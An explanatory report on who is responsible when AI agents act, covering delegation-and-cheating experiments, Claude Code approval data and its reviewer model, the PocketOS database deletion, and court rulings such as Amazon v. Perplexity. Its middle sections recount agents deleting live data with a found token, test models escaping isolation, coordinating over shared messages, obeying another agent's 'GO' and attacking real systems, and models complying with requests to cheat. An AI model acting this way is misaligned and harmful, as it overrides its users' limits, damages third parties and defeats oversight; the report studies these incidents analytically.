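- **In person.** They reported the rolls themselves.
- **By rules.** They told a machine what to report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- **By examples.** They chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine on. One was honest, one was sometimes inflated, and one had nothing but sixes.
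- **By goal.** They set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The machine then altered the rolls at random until they reached the total for that position.

About 95% of the people who reported in person were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who set a goal. In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever interface they had, and their honesty rates were similar.

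Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of cheating. People like to think of themselves as honest, and the dial lets them have the money without spelling out a lie. That seems plausible, but the researchers found no clear pattern when they asked participants about guilt and similar feelings. Also, only one of the dial's seven positions is honest, so someone who settled on the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

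The people who turned the dial to "maximize profit" were not in Henry's position. There are many honest ways to make money, but the only way to make more from a die that has already landed is to misreport it. These participants arguably intended the false reports, just as Davidson's man who raises his arm intends whatever movements that takes. They resemble Ruth in the version where she says nothing even though she knows that her agent invents symptoms.

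People usually instruct AI agents in words, and words produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote their own instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter reported asking for some cheating, which is close to the result for rules. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a language model than from a person. Words may have produced less cheating than the dial because the dial has a ready-made "maximize profit" option, while people writing instructions have to phrase the request themselves. The 15% figure may therefore apply more to products with sliders and preset goals than to chatbots.

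Language models mostly did what they were told. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In a second task, in which people reported earnings and owed a 35% tax on them that went to the Red Cross, the models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Human agents complied with about 25 to 40% of full-cheating requests across the two tasks, even though they lost money by refusing.

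Telling the models that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" had a limited effect on most of them. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own message, worked best, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the results about people should hold for longer.

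Delegation can also encourage prosocial behavior. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Whether the result feels like one's own doing

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. Psychologists can ask people about it directly or measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

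In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both methods. Fifty people played a simple game in which a character moves left or right to win or lose ten points. In some rounds the player pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the character moved. In other rounds the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. Afterwards the player estimated the time either from the key press to the voice or from the voice to the movement.

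Players perceived the first gap, but not the second, as shorter than it was, whichever kind of key they had pressed. Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response to their instruction but not over what that response leads to. The kind of key did matter when players thought about whether they had caused the movement. They mostly said they had if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they hadn't if the computer had chosen it.

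The results are good evidence that players felt less agency over the movement than over the voice, but weaker evidence that they felt none at all. The researchers adjusted the time estimates for the length of each gap, and figures adjusted this way average out to about zero across the whole experiment, so a negative figure for one gap goes with a positive figure for the other. An earlier experiment with pairs of people, which Didion and colleagues describe, had a similar result. People who gave the signal seemed to feel agency over their partner's action but not over its effect, so the loss of that feeling may come from delegation in general and have little to do with computers.

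A space bar that triggers a random move is also a poor model of an AI assistant, which is designed to do what the user wants. The command "Reorder toilet paper" falls between the two keys, because it specifies the product but not the brand. If the result carries over to assistants, users will judge that they caused the purchase but not the choice of brand, which is close to what Davidson and Ludwig would say.

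Experiments with more realistic tools have found similar results. In *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 people made music with AI tools at three levels of automation. With more automation, people had less work to do but felt less ownership of the music and less control over making it. Experts felt the loss of ownership more strongly than novices did.

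Who else controls the machine may also matter. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots and found that their sense of agency fell more when a third party programmed or operated the robot than when the robot acted by itself. The sample is tiny, but the distinction is useful for a browser like Comet. Its users may mind Perplexity's influence over the choice of brand more than they mind the automation.

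### Judging a stranger and instructing a machine

The Henry vignette measures how people judge strangers. Its readers know exactly what he asked for and how the harm came about, and they gain nothing by being lenient. The die-roll task measures what people do when they can leave a step unstated. Participants who set the dial stand to gain up to 25 cents, and nobody asks them whether dial-setters deserve blame. Neither experiment can substitute for the other, because people who would condemn Henry for ordering a hack might well turn the dial to "maximize profit".

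Together, the two sets of results suggest that vagueness makes people readier to ask for something dishonest and may also reduce the blame they get from others afterwards. Nobody has tested both effects in one experiment, for example by showing observers the dial settings and asking how much blame each person deserves. Observers might recognize a vague request for dishonesty more often than these results suggest. In the die-roll task, people classified 25% of their own written instructions as requests for cheating, while outside raters put the figure at 40%.

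### What common judgement is good for

A survey of blame measures what people think, and people can be wrong. Henry typed the same three words in Study 5 as in Study 1, but participants blamed him less in Study 5 because the story described the AI as two components. If ratings like these set the moral standard, a company could make its customers less blameworthy by publishing a description of its AI as two components. Participants may be right to judge a person more harshly than an AI in the same position, but showing that would take an argument like Keshet's rather than an average rating.

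Feelings of control are no better as a standard. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they aren't, and can feel they lack control even when they play a central causal role. A person who tells an AI system to empty someone else's bank account is guilty whether or not the theft feels like his own doing.

Real jurors hear evidence from both sides, follow a judge's instructions and argue with one another, whereas the mock jurors answered alone and online, and all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. But jurors in American injury cases often decide who caused the harm and in what proportions, and they bring their ordinary sense of causation with them. If some of them privately give an AI 15% of the fault, it matters to the victim where that 15% goes. Nguyen and colleagues compare the leakage to Elish's moral crumple zone. As a partial remedy,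 they propose letting victims collect their full compensation from any company or user who handled generative AI carelessly, though they note that this wouldn't help when the blame has moved to the victim.

Product designers can use these results without settling who is to blame. Köbis and colleagues recommend that people always have the option of doing a task themselves, and that designers avoid interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A dial that displayed "this setting will report some rolls as higher than they were" would have been nearly as explicit as the rules, and might have kept more people honest. Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as a pause for users to consider their own responsibility before the system goes ahead. In Ruth's case, the screen would have to mention the severe pain as well as the time of the appointment.

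## Usage records and incident reports from deployed agents

The mock jurors knew exactly what the restaurant owner had typed and which files the system deleted, because researchers had invented the case. When a product in daily use does something nobody asked for, people have to work out afterwards what the user typed and what the system did. Developers keep usage records, which cover millions of ordinary steps but reveal little about any one of them. Incident reports describe a single harmful step in detail, but the people who write them often have a stake in who is blamed.

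### How often people approve, interrupt and automate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97%.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read what they approve. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who studies every one will also approve 97. The August announcement describes a more informative experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the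 dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than people whose own code is at stake. Anthropic was also promoting a feature that replaces these requests, which gave it a reason to publicise people's mistakes. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

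People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what will happen to the project, while a permission request may show a line of code that takes effort to understand.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until Claude Code stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping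 in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder projects.

Users most often interrupted Claude Code to correct it or supply technical context it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Claude itself classified the sessions to produce these percentages, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

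### Whether approval makes a step the user's choice

A director who signs forty letters without reading them may bind her company to promises she didn't choose. Similarly, a user who approves a command without reading it has authorised it, but hasn't chosen it in the sense that matters to Anscombe or Davidson. The user meant to let the agent get on with the job and didn't know that this involved, say, deleting the backups.

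A user's approval of a dangerous command is weak evidence that the user is to blame. If only one person in 20 catches such a command after 50 approval requests, the fault lies at least partly with whoever designed a procedure that asks so often. A company that defended itself by saying the customer had approved the command would be using the customer as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

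Users who switch off the permission requests make a more deliberate choice. They resemble Ludwig's investor, who lets somebody else manage his money and pick the shares. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some may have allowed more than they realised, since many had written rules that allow any program in a common scripting language, which in practice allows almost any command.

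Since August 2026, a third arrangement, auto mode, has been the default for most individual and team subscribers. A second AI model reviews the riskier commands and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic instructs this reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The rule is close to Ludwig's view that a proxy who exceeds her authority is no longer acting for the principal.

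The reviewing model missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Like Claude, the reviewer has to decide what an instruction covers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

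When auto mode lets a harmful step through, Anthropic's rules and model allowed it, and the user did not click to approve it. The user may have accepted the default setting, but that is little evidence that they meant to allow the step.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder published his account about 30 hours later, and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the main first-hand source. The company that hosted the database, Railway, gave its side in a post by one of its staff, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence:

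1. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing changes before they reach customers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
2. It ran into a mismatched credential and set about fixing this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It looked for a token, a string that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
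4. The agent sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers piece together the rest from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out such requests, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

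When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it produced what he calls a confession, which quotes a rule against guessing and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane says these match Cursor's standard instructions and his company's own rules for the project. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the second rule, read very literally, might not cover what the agent did. But a contractor whose client forbade him to overwrite the project's history would know not to delete the database.

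The confession is poor evidence of what led to the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and could have produced much the same text by rereading the session. The claim that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment may be right, but the request, the token and the missing confirmation are much better established.

Several parties created the conditions for the loss:

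| Condition | Who was behind it |
|---|---|
| A routine task that didn't mention deletion | The user, at PocketOS |
| A model that treated deletion as a way to fix a credential problem | Anthropic, as developer of the model |
| A harness that ran the request | Cursor, as developer of the harness |
| Written rules with nothing to enforce them | Cursor and PocketOS |
| A powerful token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, as deployer |
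| A token with far more power than its purpose required | Railway, which designed the tokens, and PocketOS, which created this one |
| Immediate deletion without confirmation | Railway |
| No recent backup that PocketOS could reach | Railway and PocketOS |

The immediate request seems to have been harmless, and almost all the trouble came from conditions other people had already set. Railway appears in three rows although it didn't develop, deploy or use the agent. It ran a service that carried out any request that came with a valid token. This had worked well enough when the requests came from people and from programs that people had written line by line. Crane wants services like this to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

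PocketOS's share of the blame depends on what it could have known about the token. Crane says that every Railway token has full permissions and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but he concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS stored the token believing that its permissions were limited. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If someone at PocketOS had turned that setting off, the deployer would bear more of the blame.

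Anthropic would find it hard to argue that this kind of behaviour is unforeseeable, because it has adapted examples of it from its own incident log. In one, an agent met a login error and began searching through files for other tokens. In another, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete whichever job had the most similar name. A third is almost the same as UnderSpecBench's task of deleting stale branches.

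### Models that left their tests

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July and explained it more fully the next month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they have to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do, and had set up the test without direct internet access. Many copies of an internal research model got around that restriction, left one another messages on a shared system, and searched online for the test's solutions. They gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A second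 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. These tests also involved a hidden flag, this time on another machine in a fictional company's network. The prompt told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run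 the tests.

The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.
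- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

The instructions and barriers differed in ways that affect what anyone can conclude:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit the test software and retrieve the flag | Break into a machine on the network and retrieve the flag |
| What the models were told about their surroundings | OpenAI's announcements don't give the wording | That they were in a simulation without internet access |
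| Internet access | Blocked, until the models got round the block | Open by mistake |
| Limits on where to look | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | None in the prompt |
| Reaction to signs that the target was real | Some carried on, others refused to take part | One model carried on, one explained the signs away, one stopped |

### Two readings of the same behaviour

Many news reports treated the models as rebels. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) is one example. But OpenAI's first announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, and didn't use the word "rogue". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete their evaluations. Anthropic wrote that its models "did what their evaluation asked".

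On this second reading, the models pursued the goal they were given, but too hard and in the wrong place, which fits the Anthropic cases fairly well. Mythos 5 resembles Davidson's naval officer, who presses a button intending to order tea and sinks a ship. Its actions made sense as an attack on a simulated network, but they had a different effect in reality. This excuse is weaker for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic also admits that Mythos 5 went further than the company wants, whatever the model believed.

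The second reading fits the OpenAI case less well, because "the goal they were given" could refer to at least three things: the instruction to exploit the test software, OpenAI's purpose of finding out how well the models could do this, or the high scores that training had rewarded. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checks how a model found the flag. OpenAI had left that check out of its own version, so the extra effort couldn't have raised their scores. The goal of scoring well on the test as the agents imagined it predicts this behaviour better than the instruction or OpenAI's purpose does.

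By August, OpenAI was calling the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. So "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the models' aims were unrelated to what OpenAI had rewarded.

The word better fits what happened once the agents began exchanging messages. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. One paused, writing that its instructions covered the test's target but not Hugging Face. Another agent, which no person had given authority over the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

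Whether the models went rogue or did as they were told makes less difference to responsibility than the headlines suggest. At PocketOS, four companies could blame one another. Here one company had trained the model, chosen the test, written or approved the prompt, and decided which safeguards to leave off, with an outside partner involved only in Anthropic's case. The developer had either trained a model that went rogue and run it in a poorly secured environment, or given it the wrong instructions.

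### Ferguson's objection

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, thinks people should stop discussing AI systems as if they were actors. He spoke at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, and a consultant reported his remarks in Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He thinks a tool that carries out an order raises no question about how to treat the tool itself. He added that when companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told.

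That last claim is false of the PocketOS case in any ordinary sense of "told". Nobody asked the agent to delete a volume, and doing so went against the written rules. Brinsa defends the general idea by separating instructions from access. He argues that the agent broke its rules but "never exceeded the access it had been handed", and that people had supplied that access.

"Handed" is a generous word, because the agent found the token in an unrelated file and PocketOS had created it for a different purpose. A cleaner who finds a master key in a drawer can open the safe with it, but she doesn't have permission to. The agent stayed within its access only in the sense that Railway's system accepted the token. Still, Brinsa is right that the software didn't create the token, and that the token determined how much damage was possible.

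The OpenAI case is worse for Ferguson's claim because the agents got past barriers meant to deny them access. OpenAI has published the written reasoning of the agent that paused, and it shows that the agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond its task. The system was therefore departing from its instructions. Anthropic's cases fit his claim better because those models were prompted to break in and given no limits.

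Ferguson could drop the claim about obedience and keep his conclusion. A lorry with failed brakes doesn't do what the driver wants, but people still hold responsible whoever built it, serviced it or drove it knowing that the brakes were bad, rather than the lorry. This version of his view is consistent with the PocketOS incident. It doesn't determine how to divide the responsibility among Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS, and it leaves open whether a system could be both a tool and an agent in the philosophical sense, as Köhler thinks.

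Ferguson does not hold that the developer should always be liable, either. According to Brinsa, he dissented in 2024 from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, because in his view providers are liable only if they know or have reason to know that a customer will use the product unlawfully. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. The Rytr principle helps little with PocketOS, because the customer had no unlawful purpose. The DoNotPay case is closer, because Crane complains that Cursor's documentation promised guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying live systems. An agency could investigate whether that promise was misleading without deciding who deleted the database. Ferguson's position is still only a stated intention, and no court or statute has adopted it.

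### Why anti-hacking law might not reach the laboratories

A person who broke into Hugging Face would have committed an obvious crime. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that nobody could yet say who is liable when an AI agent does so without human instruction.

Intent is hard to establish under the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. (What counts as "access" is also disputed.) The staff who started these tests intended the models to attack practice targets, and nobody at either laboratory decided to enter another company's systems. The models' written reasoning sometimes reads like a decision to break in, but a model can't be a defendant. To charge the laboratory, a prosecutor would have to attribute the model's apparent purpose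 to it, and it is far from clear that the law allows this.

A company can be at fault without having intended any harm. A man who shoots at what he thinks is a straw target and hits a passer-by didn't mean to shoot anyone, but he may have been careless about where he set up the range. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also says that its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these tests. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have checked the internet connections and read the logs more closely.

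These facts would matter in a negligence claim because they concern what the companies knew and which precautions they left out. They also illustrate the problem of many hands, since the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests were not the ones who had seen the warning signs.

### How the cases compare with other failures

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can belong to more than one. Its definition of AI agents is broader than this report's and includes some chatbots. It classifies 453 incidents as ones where a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and the other 242 as ones where the system mostly worked by itself.

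The largest group, "boundary violation", has 261 incidents in which a system reached further or did more than its user understood they had delegated. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues list a deletion by a Cursor agent, which matches the PocketOS incident, under "no timely intervention". The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. It also looks like a boundary violation, and until Railway recovered the data it would have counted as a failure with "no effective repair".

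The databases' records stop in June 2026, so they don't include the cases disclosed in July. Those cases probably fit best under "failure goes undetected", in which nobody notices an error before it affects other people. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them until July. But the categories fit awkwardly, because they cover breakdowns between deployed systems and the people who use or encounter them. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and Hugging Face hadn't delegated anything to them.

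All 12 kinds of failure occurred with both closely supervised and largely unsupervised systems. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up a system as well as on the model. The PocketOS incident supports this, since the deletion would have been only a nuisance if Railway had delayed it by 48 hours.

### Frequency and other instructions

None of this shows how common such events are. Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported publicly, and even that record is patchy. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, one database had 20, the other had 16, and only six were in both. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations. If each database had picked its incidents independently and at random, the total number would be roughly

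$$\frac{20\times 16}{6}\approx 53$$

The two databases together listed 30 incidents. The true total is probably higher than the estimate of 53, because famous cases tend to reach both databases, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also excludes incidents that never reach a public database, such as when a small company quietly restores a backup.

The six runs that Anthropic found amount to about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but that rate is a poor guide to other settings. The internet connection may have been properly closed in most tests, so the rate among models that could reach real targets might be much higher. Usage records give a clearer total to measure against, but less information about harm. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending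 an email to a customer. The records don't show how many of those actions anyone regretted.

An incident report also can't show what a model would have done under other instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. This is plausible, but six runs under one kind of prompt can't confirm it. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports rerunning the PocketOS job, so it is unknown whether a plainer rule, such as "never delete a storage volume", would have saved the database.

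## Court decisions on whose act it was

A court has to decide who did something even when nobody can rerun the job to find out what caused it. The decision is usually about one verb in one law, such as "access" in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser. Other courts have had to decide who made a promise, who knew about a mistake and who turned down a job applicant.

### How Amazon v. Perplexity began

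Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that it added a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released a version that bypassed it within 24 hours. Amazon sued that November.

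The dispute depends on how the parts of Comet communicate. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes how the Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return; only the browser contacts Amazon.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and on a similar California law. The federal act creates crimes but also lets victims sue. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

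- intentionally accessed a computer,
- without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- and thereby obtained information
- from a "protected" computer, which covers practically any computer on the internet,
- causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She thought Amazon would probably win because Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's 69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, she said at the hearing that people ought to be able to use such assistants, but that she was "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute.

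The judge focused on permission and assumed that Perplexity was the one who needed it. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticizes her for not considering whether an AI agent should be treated like a browser or like a human assistant with delegated authority. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

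### The ruling of 4 August 2026

At the June hearing, the appeals judges tried out different descriptions of what Comet does. Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on the investors' website Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The opinion, by Judge Milan Smith, lifted the injunction. Its argument goes roughly like this:

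1. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a particular part of it. The judges took this from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of 2021.
2. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.
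4. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but those activities "by themselves" don't amount to entering Amazon's computers.
5. So it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Step 2 rules out the Assistant but not Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited, which comes from the federal firearms laws, includes corporations. On that step alone, Perplexity could have accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as a tool, just as a burglar can open a window with a crowbar. Steps 3 and 4 rule that out. Because the judges never had to attribute a purpose to software, they didn't need to answer Hinderaker's question about intent.

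The judges supported their reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They thought that holding Perplexity liable would take the statute far from its purpose of preventing hacking, and might also expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges found this harm rather abstract, and expected users to hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience because they had chosen to use it. That prediction about blame is separate from the legal question of who accessed the site. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) had also cited a report that attackers could hijack Comet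 to steal data, but the judges thought the evidence of this risk was limited.

The ruling is narrow. It addressed only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far. McCarthy quotes the court as saying that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as a tort claim (a claim for a civil wrong). Cooley says the result might differ for a system that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website.

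The words "for statutory purposes" limit the opinion further. The judges only needed to decide whether the Assistant was a person under one statute, and something can act without being a person in that sense, as a horse does. Köhler, who thinks a machine can be an agent and an instrument at the same time, could therefore accept every step of the opinion, and so could Keshet, who thinks no language model is a responsible agent.

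### Two earlier cases about Facebook

Each side had a precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The company combined people's social media accounts in one place, with their permission, and caused promotional messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California district court decided that a browser extension wasn't accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer.

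| | Power Ventures | BrandTotal's extension | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Caused messages to be sent | Collected data already on the user's computer | Opened pages and placed orders |
| What contacted the website | The company's own systems | The user's browser | The user's browser |
| Did the company access the website? | Yes | No | Probably not |

The judges found neither case a perfect match. The analysis in *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorisation, and Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the court there assumed, with little explanation, that the company had accessed Facebook.

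The two earlier cases also differ from each other in two ways. Power Ventures acted on the website and used its own systems to do so, while the extension did neither. Comet acts on the website, as Power Ventures did, but reaches it through the user's browser, as the extension did. The judges therefore couldn't tell from the precedents which difference mattered, and they decided that it was how the software reached the website.

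### The route and the choice

But the route can't be the only test. Suppose a criminal takes control of a stranger's laptop and uses it to log in to the stranger's bank. Every request to the bank comes from the laptop, but nobody would say that the stranger, rather than the criminal, accessed the bank. Comet is different because the user installed it and asked it to shop. So the ruling makes sense only if the user's request counts as well as the route, and the judges did stress that the Assistant depends on the user's direction.

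The ruling doesn't depend on who chose the individual steps. In every version below, the same model could choose the product by the same process:

| User's request | Where the browser runs | Who accesses Amazon, if the route decides it | Who accesses Amazon, if the choice of shop decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reorder toilet paper from Amazon" | User's laptop | User | User |
| "Order paper towels" | User's laptop | User | Perplexity |
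| "Reorder toilet paper from Amazon" | Perplexity's servers | Perhaps Perplexity | User |
| "Order paper towels" | Perplexity's servers | Perhaps Perplexity | Perplexity |

A company can change the answer in the third column by moving the browser from its data centre to the customer's laptop, and the customer might never notice. Wilson Sonsini similarly advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools visit. This is sensible legal advice, but moving the browser gives customers no more say over which brand they receive.

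Other courts have given less weight to who owns the machine. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's post, compares the case with *Cablevision*, a copyright dispute over a remote video recorder. The cable company owned the recorder, but the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Goldman observes that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online, and he expects them to look more closely at what software companies do to help their users. He thinks a company that does too much may become the legally relevant actor, though the limit is still unclear.

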